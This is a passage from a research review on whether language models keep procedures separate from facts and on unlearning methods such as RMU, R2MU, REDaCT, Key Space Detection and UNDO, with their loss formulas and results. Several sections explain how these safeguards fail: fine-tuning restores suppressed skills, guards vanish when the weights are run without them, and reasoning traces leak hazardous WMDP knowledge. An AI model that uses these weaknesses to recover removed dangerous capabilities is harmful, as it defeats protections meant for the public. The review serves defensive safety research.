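| Travel | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 | 888 |
| Zoom | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 | 761 |
| Insurance | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 | 1,026 |

On travel, Dennis and colleagues also tried ranks of 16 and 64. All four LoRA models scored between 2.10 and 2.54, and the highest rank did worst. The models finished nearly all their conversations but often took wrong paths. They had learned the style of these conversations but had not reliably learned the procedure.

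On conversations that neither model had seen in training, the rank-32 travel model predicted the text better than the fully fine-tuned one, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89, but followed the procedure much worse. A tester who measured only how well the models predict transcripts would have picked the one that is worse at following the procedure.

To explain the failure, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and broke the difference into independent patterns, ordered by size. The mean effective rank ranged from 761 to 1,026. The best possible rank-128 change would capture only 43% to 51% of the difference, measured by the sum of the squared changes. The MLP blocks needed the most patterns. They conclude that a procedure is spread across hundreds of dimensions in each weight matrix.

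The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that these LoRA models failed. Effective rank describes the change that one training run made, not the smallest change that would have taught the procedure. A rank-128 change cannot reproduce that particular update, but a quite different rank-128 change might produce the same behaviour. Full fine-tuning also picks up wording and subject matter, such as the facts about Zoom's settings and error codes in the Zoom conversations. Dennis and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of an update that taught only facts or only a style, so the high effective ranks may have little to do with procedures.

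The LoRA models might also have done better with other settings. Dennis and colleagues used a single LoRA learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Another rate might have helped. They argue otherwise because the rank-32 travel model had already reached a low loss, but their own results show that a low loss does not guarantee good behaviour. They also trained the travel LoRA models for 20 passes through the data, although the rank-32 model's loss on unseen conversations was lowest after three, so overtraining may explain part of the gap. They suggest giving the MLP blocks a higher rank than the attention weights, but did not try it.

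The grades also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations, played the customers and graded the results. When GPT-4.1 graded the same conversations, full fine-tuning still scored highest in every case, but by a smaller margin. On travel, the LoRA models scored 3.10 to 3.69 for task success, against 4.32 for full fine-tuning. All the models came from the Qwen family, and all the workflows were customer service. The experiment shows fairly well that a model can learn the wording of a procedure without learning its decisions, but it provides little evidence about how far apart a model stores a procedure and its facts.

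### Circuits for arithmetic

To find which parts of a model do arithmetic, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connections or units that can largely produce a behaviour on its own. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", and copy the activity of one part from one run into the other. If the answer shifts, that part contributes to it. Testing every part this way would take too long, so recent studies estimate the shifts from gradients.

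*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) applied this approach to five models with about 2 to 8 billion weights each. The researchers found a circuit for each of ten tasks and tested whether the circuit for one task could also do another. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 whether it was written in digits or words, but a different circuit to spell out the expression without calculating it. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on how the prompt was written. The circuits for calculation were also largely separate from those for grammar.

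In one task, the model had to say which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. The two largest models were right at least 99.8% of the time. But the circuit for this decision did not consistently resemble the one for calculation, and neither circuit could fully replace the other. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models do not decide on an order and then calculate, as a pupil would. The models may instead work on several terms at once, or rely on memory and rules of thumb.

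If that is right, a model that answers in one go may not store the order of steps as a separate record that could be removed. The evidence is still thin, because Kisako and colleagues used one method for finding circuits and looked mainly at the first token of each answer. They also warn that circuits with little overlap may still depend on each other, since a few shared connections can matter a great deal.

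A larger study suggests that models do reuse one mechanism for the same kind of sum, whether it is written in digits or words. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the problems in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of units that mattered most for the problems in digits. When a model made little use of these units on a problem in words, it almost always got the problem wrong. When it used them more, it was right more often, though far from always. Models whose circuits for digits and English overlapped more were also more accurate in English.

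This is some evidence that addition has an identifiable location in a model. But de Varda and colleagues cannot tell what the units compute. The units might hold single-digit sums, the rule for carrying, or both, and a developer would need to know which before removing one and keeping the other.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The circuits shared units within a domain but were distinct across domains. A procedure and its component facts will often belong to the same domain, in which case this division would not separate them.

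The clearest separation between a method and its facts comes from a very small model. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The problems covered the four basic operations on numbers of up to three digits. The solutions followed a school method called GASING, which works from left to right, the order in which a language model produces text.

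In one study, researchers saved copies of a model during training and tested what each had learned. In one test, they blocked the model from using an earlier step that the current step needed, and compared the damage with that from blocking an unrelated earlier step. Blocking the needed step did more harm, even when the model still answered fewer than 10% of new problems correctly. The model had already learned which steps depend on which, but it kept getting the small sums wrong and carrying the errors through to the end.

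Accuracy then rose to about 60% as the small sums improved. At the same time, the correct digit became easier to read from the model's last layers just before the model wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which a person remembers that 7 plus 8 is 15. The finished model solved more than 80% of new problems.

This model learned the structure of the method before the facts the method uses, which would be hard to explain if the two were a single thing. However, every training example spelled out the method, and the model wrote down each step before taking the next. A large model that learns arithmetic from ordinary text may learn it in a different order or store it differently.

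### Inference over several steps

Models can also combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. To answer "What is the capital of the country that paella comes from?", a model needs to link paella to Spain and Spain to Madrid. Researchers call Spain the bridge and each link a hop. If a model follows the hops in order, its early layers should find the bridge and its later layers the answer.

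Some models seem to work out the intermediate answer to a two-step question (the bridge) in earlier layers than the final answer. In the model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge was already highly probable by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer began to rise only after that. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes several other studies in which different layers handle different stages.

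But the order does not always hold. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested models on questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-hop question became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge did. A model that worked through the hops strictly in order could not produce that pattern. A word may be readable in a layer without the model using it there. Even so, the results make it risky to treat a model's layers as the steps of a procedure.

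A related idea is that facts sit in lower layers and reasoning happens in higher ones. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reached this conclusion by comparing a model's quick answers with its deliberate ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, show that such comparisons can easily mislead. They measured activity inside one model on 24 benchmarks, some mainly about knowledge and others mainly about reasoning. Activity in the lower layers differed clearly between benchmarks, but the differences depended heavily on how each prompt ended. When Wang and colleagues added the same ending to every prompt, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed a good deal. The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks never differed significantly on this measure.

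Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the correct option of a multiple-choice question from the model's internal state before the model began to answer. The classifier did 69 percentage points better than always choosing the most common option on the science questions in SciQ, but only 18 points better on the logic questions in LogiQA. Those figures are for Qwen2.5 7B, and two other models showed a larger contrast between knowledge and reasoning. The model seems to recall facts before it starts to answer, but to work out logical answers mostly as it writes. The test cannot show that separate parts of the model handle recall and reasoning, because the researchers changed nothing inside the models and the wrong options often resemble the right one more closely in logic questions than in science questions.

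Recalling a fact can also involve several steps. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), models that reason before answering can produce correct facts they almost never reach otherwise, partly because a model first recalls related facts that help it find the right one. Facts it invents along the way make the final answer less accurate. Damaging a model's reasoning could therefore make it seem to have lost facts it still stores.

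### Evidence in the wrong direction

Psychologists have good grounds for treating speech and memory for faces as separate when some brain injuries destroy only speech and others destroy only memory for faces. The evidence that language models store procedures and facts separately is more one-sided. The edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged recall but not logic, and in the sheep problem it left the plan intact but caused an error in a sum. The half-trained model of Lumbantobing and Situngkir had learned how the steps fit together but not the small sums. In both cases, the model had the procedure but lacked some of the facts. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous procedure needs a model that keeps the facts but lacks the procedure.

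A model can have the facts about a domain without a procedure that uses them. Before Dennis and colleagues began training, their base model had presumably learned a good deal about insurance but nothing about their 55-step workflow. The LoRA models that reached the end of the workflow by wrong paths are a less clear example, because they also handled the customers' details badly. All of these models lacked the procedure because they had never properly learned it. None of the experiments took a model that had mastered a procedure and removed the procedure while leaving the facts intact.

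The separations researchers have found between abilities in language models are too coarse to show whether a procedure can be removed while its component facts are kept. Arithmetic is largely separate from grammar, but nobody has shown that carrying is separate from the addition table in a large model. Selective removal may still be possible, especially where a procedure consists of decisions about what to do next and the facts are ordinary knowledge with many other uses. It seems less likely to work for procedures like long multiplication, where the model may have memorised some of the steps as facts.

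## Methods that suppress a skill in an existing model

Most published unlearning methods start from a trained model. Some adjust its weights, some delete parts of it, and others leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs. All of them use the examples in the forget set to define what to remove, so the effect on a procedure depends on what the method does to each word of those examples, including the words that state ordinary facts.

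### Three standard losses

Unlearning usually trains a model to minimize the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, one for each set of examples. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient difference, maximum entropy and representation misdirection, which represent the main approaches. These methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set:

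loss(θ) = −a × F(θ) + b × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. F(θ) is the average of −log p over the tokens of the forget set, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. R(θ) is the same average for the retain set. The version in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) includes the numbers a and b, which set the strength of each part. Because of the minus sign, training makes the forget examples less probable while keeping the retain examples probable.

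The weakness is that −log p has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred and 9.2 when p is one in ten thousand, so training can always reduce the loss by lowering p further. This may break the model before training stops. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. When asked where the Eiffel Tower was, it correctly answered Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

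Maximum entropy avoids this by giving training a definite end point, at which the model is completely unsure. For an example of T tokens, Yuan and colleagues write the forget part as:

forget part = (1/T) × Σ KL(Pₜ ‖ U)

Pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, and Σ sums over all T positions. U gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/K. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Pₜ is from U. It equals log K − H(Pₜ), where H(Pₜ) is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. With a vocabulary of four tokens, KL is 1.39 if the model gives one token all the probability, 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two, and 0, the lowest value training can reach, if it gives all four the same probability.

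Yuan and colleagues chose this end point partly because nobody can predict how an oracle model would answer questions about the forgotten material. When they tested a stand-in for the oracle on invented authors, GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as fabrications. The new loss, maximum entropy, also did less damage than gradient difference. After Llama 3 8B unlearned facts about 20 real people, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, fell from 75.5% to 27.1% with gradient difference, but only to 69.5% with maximum entropy.

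Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the model. Li and colleagues introduced it together with the WMDP benchmark. As a model reads a token t, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. RMU uses the activations M(t) of one middle layer:

forget part = average of ‖M(t) − c × u‖² over the forget tokens

retain part = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain tokens

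The double bars with the small 2 stand for a squared distance, and M₀(t) is what the original model produces for the same token. The researcher draws u, a list of random numbers, once at the start, and the positive number c sets its size. The total loss is the forget part plus the retain part multiplied by a weight, γ. Training moves the activations for forget text towards one meaningless point and keeps those for other text where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* proves that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

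None of these losses has a term for the order of steps. Suppose the forget set contains worked solutions to problems such as 23 × 14. Gradient difference lowers the probability of a component fact, such as "12" after "four times 3 is", just as it lowers the probability of a procedural step, such as the 0 that starts the second row. Maximum entropy flattens the model's predicted distribution in both places. RMU disrupts the activations for the whole passage, so the model may fail before it reaches the first step. A researcher can try to protect the facts by putting single-digit products in the retain set, but the outcome depends on how well the two sets separate facts from steps.

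An average over tokens is also a poor measure of how well a model chooses the next step. In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, one model predicted the conversations better than another but followed the workflow much worse. Unlearning could produce the opposite, a model that predicts the transcripts badly but still chooses the right next step.

Lee and colleagues came closer than most to testing the removal of a procedure. They trained models on English text and arithmetic, then made them unlearn multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with maximum entropy, a model solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%. A short round of fine-tuning restored the lost ability, so they regarded these methods as suppression and went on to train a fresh model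 on the unlearned model's outputs.

### Deleting neurons

Researchers can also remove the parts of a model that seem to support a skill. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) did this for computer programming with a method they call selective pruning. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but it raised a question that researchers working on later methods have not answered.

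The method deletes neurons, the individual units inside a layer, each of which outputs one number. For every neuron n, it calculates a score:

score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε)

I_forget(n) and I_retain(n) are the neuron's average absolute output on the forget set and the retain set, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron scores about 20 if it averages 2.0 on code and 0.1 on other text, and about 1 if it averages 2.0 on both. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of MLP neurons by setting their weights to zero, then recalculated the scores and repeated.

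In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, which had 6.7 billion weights, cutting accuracy on code by about 35% also cut accuracy on general text by 5%. Cutting accuracy on code by about 80% raised the loss on general text to about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary writing, which suggests that a procedure may be hard to separate from closely related knowledge.

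These accuracies measure how often the model predicted the next token, not whether it could write a working program. Much of code is predictable from its punctuation and layout, so a model could lose a good deal of accuracy because it no longer handles brackets and indentation, yet retain the procedure for sorting a list. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to deal with prompts in the usual format of code. They suspect that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not retrain the pruned models to test this.

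### Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection

A neuron often serves more than one skill, so deleting it to remove one can damage others. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found that two neurons in Gemma 2B that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. They therefore propose two methods that leave the weights unchanged.

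The first, Neuron Adjust, changes the values of selected neurons while the model is answering. To suppress mathematics and keep programming, for example, it works as follows:

1. Run questions of both kinds through the model. For each neuron, record the mean and standard deviation of its input value, which are μ_f and σ_f for mathematics (forget) and μ_r and σ_r for programming (retain). Treat both sets of values as bell curves.
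2. Select the neurons whose two means differ most, such as the top 3%.
3. When a selected neuron takes a value v on a new question, calculate how likely v is under each curve. Call the results p_f and p_r. If v fits the programming curve at least as well, leave it alone.
4. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), replace v with μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f.

The last formula moves the value to the other curve, on the opposite side of the mean. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on mathematics, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on programming. A value of 5 fits mathematics far better, so the method replaces it about 97% of the time. Since 5 is one standard deviation above the mathematics mean, the new value is one standard deviation below the programming mean, or −2.

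Neuron Adjust adjusts each neuron separately, regardless of which step the model has reached. The model keeps generating text, but some of its internal values are wrong at every token. In a calculation with several steps, this could cause errors anywhere, including in the choice of operation, a sum or a copied digit.

Key Space Detection looks at all the neurons of a layer together and decides whether the model may answer at all. Li, Sun and Weng ran the forget questions through the model and recorded the neurons' outputs at the last token of each question. They then drew a box around these outputs. A new question falls inside the box if, for every neuron i, its output vᵢ satisfies:

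μᵢ − α × σᵢ < vᵢ < μᵢ + α × σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on the forget questions, and α sets the size of the box. If the neurons' outputs all fall inside the box at any point during an answer, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the mathematics questions. With α between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and no programming questions, and above 20 a few programming questions fell inside. The box can be this wide because a programming question falls outside it if even one of the thousands of neurons is out of range.

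Li, Sun and Weng tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (MBPP) and reading comprehension in English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic (MLQA). For mathematics and programming, they used four models with 2 to 70 billion weights. On most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered the target score by over 80% of its original value, while scores on other skills and on the general knowledge exam MMLU fell by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less selective. When it suppressed German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the score in at least one other language also fell sharply. Selective pruning could suppress mathematics and keep programming, but when it was used to suppress programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons.

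The figures are somewhat inflated, because Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result. A bigger problem is that the method only suppresses the skill. When Key Space Detection blocks a mathematics question, the model gets it wrong because the system has replaced its answer. The weights are unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets the full skill back. The check may still be useful to a company that serves a model from its own computers, but it offers no protection once other people can download the weights.

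The check responds to activations like those that GSM8K questions produce, rather than to mathematics in general. Li, Sun and Weng point out that a question outside the box is guaranteed to be unaffected. This protects unrelated questions, but it also leaves the model able to do any mathematics that falls outside, perhaps because it comes up halfway through a request to scale a recipe. They tested Python on a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases, which checks the programs more strictly but does not show what happens when a user asks for the same program in an unfamiliar way. Pochinkov and Schoots's question about prompt formats therefore applies here too.

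The relevant test for separating a procedure from its component facts would compare a long multiplication with a simple question such as 7 × 8. Both might fall inside the box, or both might fall outside it. Li, Sun and Weng did not test this, and they acknowledge that separating one skill from another that depends on it will need a finer analysis.

### Reasoning that gives the answer away

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Such a model can answer every question about a subject wrong and still reveal information about the subject in its trace.

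Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two DeepSeek reasoning models. The smaller model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then had o3-mini sort the reasoning traces into four categories: those that contained only irrelevant material, added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer. If the last three categories count as leaks, 19.7% of the traces leaked.

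RMU may not suppress knowledge that the model reaches by reasoning step by step. A likely reason is that RMU changes the model's activations on the documents in the forget set, while reasoning traces are written in a different style, with many phrases such as "wait" and "let me think". The usual multiple-choice test also misses this knowledge because it scores only the model's final answer.

Two simple remedies failed. Forcing the model to start with an empty trace left 18.9% of the traces leaking, and penalising words such as "wait" during unlearning left 19.6%. Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore extended RMU to the traces themselves and named the result R2MU. They cut each forget document into N pieces and had the model reason about each piece, which gave them the traces r₁ to r_N. They then added two parts to the RMU loss:

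loss = RMU loss + α × unthinking part + β × reasoning part

The unthinking part is the average of ‖M(rᵢ) − c × u‖² over these traces, which pushes the model's activations on them toward the same meaningless point as for the documents. The reasoning part is the average of ‖M(r) − M₀(r)‖² over worked solutions to mathematics problems, which keeps the model's activations on them close to their original values. The numbers α and β set the strength of each part.

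The table gives the results as percentages. The reasoning score is the mean of the scores on two mathematics tests and a test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | None | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| | RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| | R2MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14 billion weights | None | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
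| | RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| | R2MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

Without the reasoning part, the smaller model leaked just as little but scored zero on all three reasoning tests. The training examples came from biology and cybersecurity, yet the model lost the ability to do mathematics. Traces on different subjects evidently share a great deal inside the model, so a method that targets them to remove one procedure can easily destroy the general skill of working in steps.

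A later study casts doubt on what the low leak rates mean. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used R2MU to make a model forget facts about invented authors. On 95% to 100% of the questions about those authors, the model disclosed nothing because its reasoning collapsed into illegible fragments and repeated words, and it usually didn't reach an answer.

The same thing may have happened in the original experiments. Wang, Fan and colleagues counted a trace as a success if it contained only irrelevant material, so gibberish would have counted. Their results do not show how often gibberish occurred, and the collapse rate could be quite different for another forget set or other settings. But a low leak rate alone is weak evidence that a model has lost the steps and kept its ability to reason about the subject.

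Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, intervenes while the model is writing. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence for forgotten information. When it finds a leak, the system cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts a corrective embedding and lets the model continue from there. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, and the corrective one corresponds to no real word. Maccoby and Wang learn it in advance by minimising:

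loss = L_idk + max(0, m_f − L_forget) + max(0, L_retain − m_r)

Each L is the model's loss on one possible continuation after the inserted embedding, and a lower loss means the continuation is more likely. Training lowers L_idk, the loss on a polite statement that the model does not know. The second term raises L_forget, the loss on the original leaking text, but becomes zero once that loss exceeds the margin m_f, so training does not keep raising it without limit as gradient difference does. The third term keeps L_retain, the loss on ordinary reasoning about other authors, from rising too high. The model's weights do not change.

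Maccoby and Wang tested forget sets with 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. On the 8-billion-weight model, no final answer leaked, and the traces scored between 0.977 and 1.000 on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting. The model refused coherently every time. Its score on other questions was 0.771 to 0.786, compared with 0.787 before unlearning and 0.549 to 0.585 with R2MU. Answers to forget questions took 5.9% longer. Most of these questions came word for word from the forget set, but the method also blocked every answer to newly written, indirect questions about the same facts. The results call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both labelled the classifier's training sentences and graded the main results, although Maccoby and Wang also compared its grades with GPT-4o's.

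Like Key Space Detection, REDaCT is a guard around an unchanged model, and Maccoby and Wang describe it as a mitigation at the time of use, not deletion. They note that the classifier may miss a leak that is spread over several sentences. This would be a particular problem for procedures, which nearly always take several sentences to describe. "Yeast produces carbon dioxide" and "the loaf sets at about 95 °C" are each harmless alone. If the classifier flags such sentences, it blocks the component facts, but if it passes them, it may let the whole recipe through. To avoid both problems, it would have to track the order of the steps and the conditions between them.

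### Different targets, different objectives

RMU and related methods came out of work on factual knowledge, and they may not suit other things a model learns. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) argues that unlearning is several different problems. Developers already use different training objectives to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse requests or adopt a style, so they should expect to need different objectives to remove different things.

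They compare dangerous knowledge with toxic language. For knowledge, they modify RMU to compare only the direction of the activations and ignore their size:

forget part = 1 − cos(M(t), u)

The cosine is 1 when the activations point the same way as the random vector u, and 0 when they are at right angles to it. The method also learns during training how to balance forgetting and retaining, because the best balance varied widely between models.

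This approach reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. To find out why, Atil and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of different layers. The direction that marked text as toxic changed considerably from one layer to the next, so an intervention in a single layer would miss most of it. They therefore wrote a second objective that covers nine layers:

forget part = Σ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

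Here hᵢ is the list of activations at layer i for the last token of a toxic text, and wᵢ is the toxic direction in that layer. The product hᵢ · wᵢ is zero when the two are at right angles, so training it toward zero removes the toxic component in each layer. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%, depending on the model.

The results for knowledge were less consistent. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and general knowledge in one score from 0 to 1, which falls to zero if the model does no better than guessing on MMLU. Their method had the best score on three of the four models they tested. On Mistral 7B, for example, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.40 for RMU. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.00, while the original model scored 0.29, so the unlearning had almost certainly wiped out the model's general knowledge.

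The experiments support the narrow claim that an objective for knowledge can work badly on toxicity. They leave open whether procedures also need their own objective, because Atil and colleagues group factual and procedural information together as dangerous knowledge and test both with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. A habit of abusive language also differs from factual knowledge much more than a recipe differs from the facts about its ingredients. Still, their approach suggests that it would be sensible to find out how a model represents a procedure before designing the loss. Nobody has yet done this for a procedure with known steps.

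### What the tests covered

The methods aim at very different targets, and most of the tests score something other than the steps:

| Method | Target in the tests | What researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Multiplication and division | Correct answers |
| Selective pruning | Programming in general, or Python | Prediction of the next token |
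| Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection | School mathematics, Python, seven languages | Answers and programs |
| R2MU | WMDP subjects | Multiple-choice answers, leaks in traces |
| REDaCT | Facts about invented authors | Disclosure in answers and traces |
| Atil and colleagues' objectives | WMDP subjects, toxic language | Multiple-choice answers, toxicity of text |

Many of the mathematics and programming problems take several steps. A GSM8K problem may involve working out a price, multiplying it by a quantity and subtracting a discount. But the target was school mathematics as a whole, which includes many methods of solution, and the score depends on the final number. A wrong answer could mean that the model forgot a multiplication fact, took the steps in the wrong order or refused to answer. The tests of reasoning models examine the steps more closely, but they measure whether the model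 has forgotten information, and the R2MU experiments use multi-step problems to check what the model has kept.

None of these studies defined a single procedure, suppressed it and then tested its steps and its component facts separately. The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest, because addition is a component of long multiplication and much of the model's ability to add survived. But the forget set covered all multiplication, so a model that unlearned it perfectly would also lose 4 × 3 = 12. To remove long multiplication and keep its facts, a researcher would have to put the single-digit products in the retain set.

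## Methods that train the model again without the skill

Methods that edit a trained model leave most of its weights close to their old values, and a little further training often brings the lost ability back. To test whether better edits could solve this problem, Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate an oracle's ideal answers, but the model still relearned the lost skill quickly. Results like this have led researchers to copy the behavior of unlearned models into newly initialized ones, or to control what a model learns in the first place.

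### Copying an oracle

Lee and colleagues trained two small models with about 300 million weights each. They trained the reference model on English web text and arithmetic problems in all four operations. For the oracle, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text. A program generated the problems, some as equations ("12 + 7 = 19") and others as short stories about marbles or cookies.

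They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle, which reduced the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities almost to zero. Judged by its outputs, the reference model had unlearned multiplication. Given 7 × 8, it responded almost exactly like a model that had never been taught to multiply.

Next, they fine-tuned both models on multiplication and division for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and recorded the best score any run had reached at each point. The copy regained the skill much faster than the oracle learned it. A second copy, which started from random weights and imitated the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The pattern was the same when 100-million-weight models had to lose Korean and keep English.

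The two copies gave nearly the same answers and differed only in their starting weights, so the old weights must have kept something that helped the first copy relearn. No loss that depends only on outputs can distinguish between the copies. The experiment does not rule out losses that act on a model's internal activity, and the models were very small by 2026 standards.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

Anyone who had an oracle would simply use it, so Lee and colleagues tried copying an ordinary unlearned model instead. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The new method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has three steps:

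1. Apply an unlearning method to the trained model, which becomes the teacher.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the original kinds of training text, including multiplication and division problems.

The teacher's probabilities are useless on those problems, and the student learns to match them. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it should not acquire anything that remains in the teacher's weights but does not show in those outputs.

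Before unlearning, the reference model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems. Maximum entropy lowered these scores to 80% and 1.3%, a better balance than RMU achieved. It took only ten training steps, but the result was sensitive to the learning rate. At two thirds of the chosen rate, the model still solved 12.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and at about three times the chosen rate, it solved only 4.5% of the addition and subtraction problems.

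The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model retrained without the unwanted problems. In arithmetic, the RMU student was less resistant, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its weaker teacher. Distillation makes unlearning harder to reverse, but there is no reason to expect it to make unlearning more selective, because the student also copies the teacher's new mistakes on addition problems.

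The student needs as many training steps as the original model did, but this method needs fewer labels than filtering the training data. A developer who filters has to check all of the data, while the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of it.

### UNDO

Lee and colleagues reduced the computing cost by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. They call this method Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO:

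1. Unlearn as before, which gives a suppressed model with weights θ_suppressed.
2. Make a copy and damage all its weights:

   θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. Stop when it regains at least 95% of that model's score on the retained tasks, or after one pass through the training text.

N is a set of random numbers like those a new model starts with. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0, the copy keeps the old weights. If α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

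For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. In the experiments, too, α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

More damage slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. An α of 0.2 helped for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

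The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model from Google. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material but reduced the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, to 37% with α = 0.35, and to 25% with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing. Even at the mildest setting, UNDO had about the same trade-off between robustness and general knowledge as other methods.

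Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used to train the model originally. In the small experiments, recovery at α = 0.6 took about 20% of the original training text for arithmetic and 35% for language. The explanation is plausible, but if large models need similar shares, only a company that can afford a substantial part of a full training run could use the method at full strength.

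### How close the arithmetic test comes

The maximum-entropy teacher kept most of its ability to add, one component of long multiplication, but the forget set included the multiplication facts. The numbers in the multiplication and division problems ran from 1 to 20, so 81 of the 400 possible pairs have two single-digit numbers. One sample division problem, 36 / 9 = 4, is a fact from the multiplication table. Lee and colleagues report one combined score for multiplication and division, which does not show whether the model lost 3 × 4 and 17 × 18 to the same degree.

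The model may not have had a procedure for multiplication. With only 400 pairs of numbers and about 500,000 multiplication and division problems in the training data, it could have memorised every product. The equations go straight from the question to the answer, with no intermediate rows. Solving the word problems is a little closer to following a procedure, since the model has to decide which operation to use, but most need only one operation.

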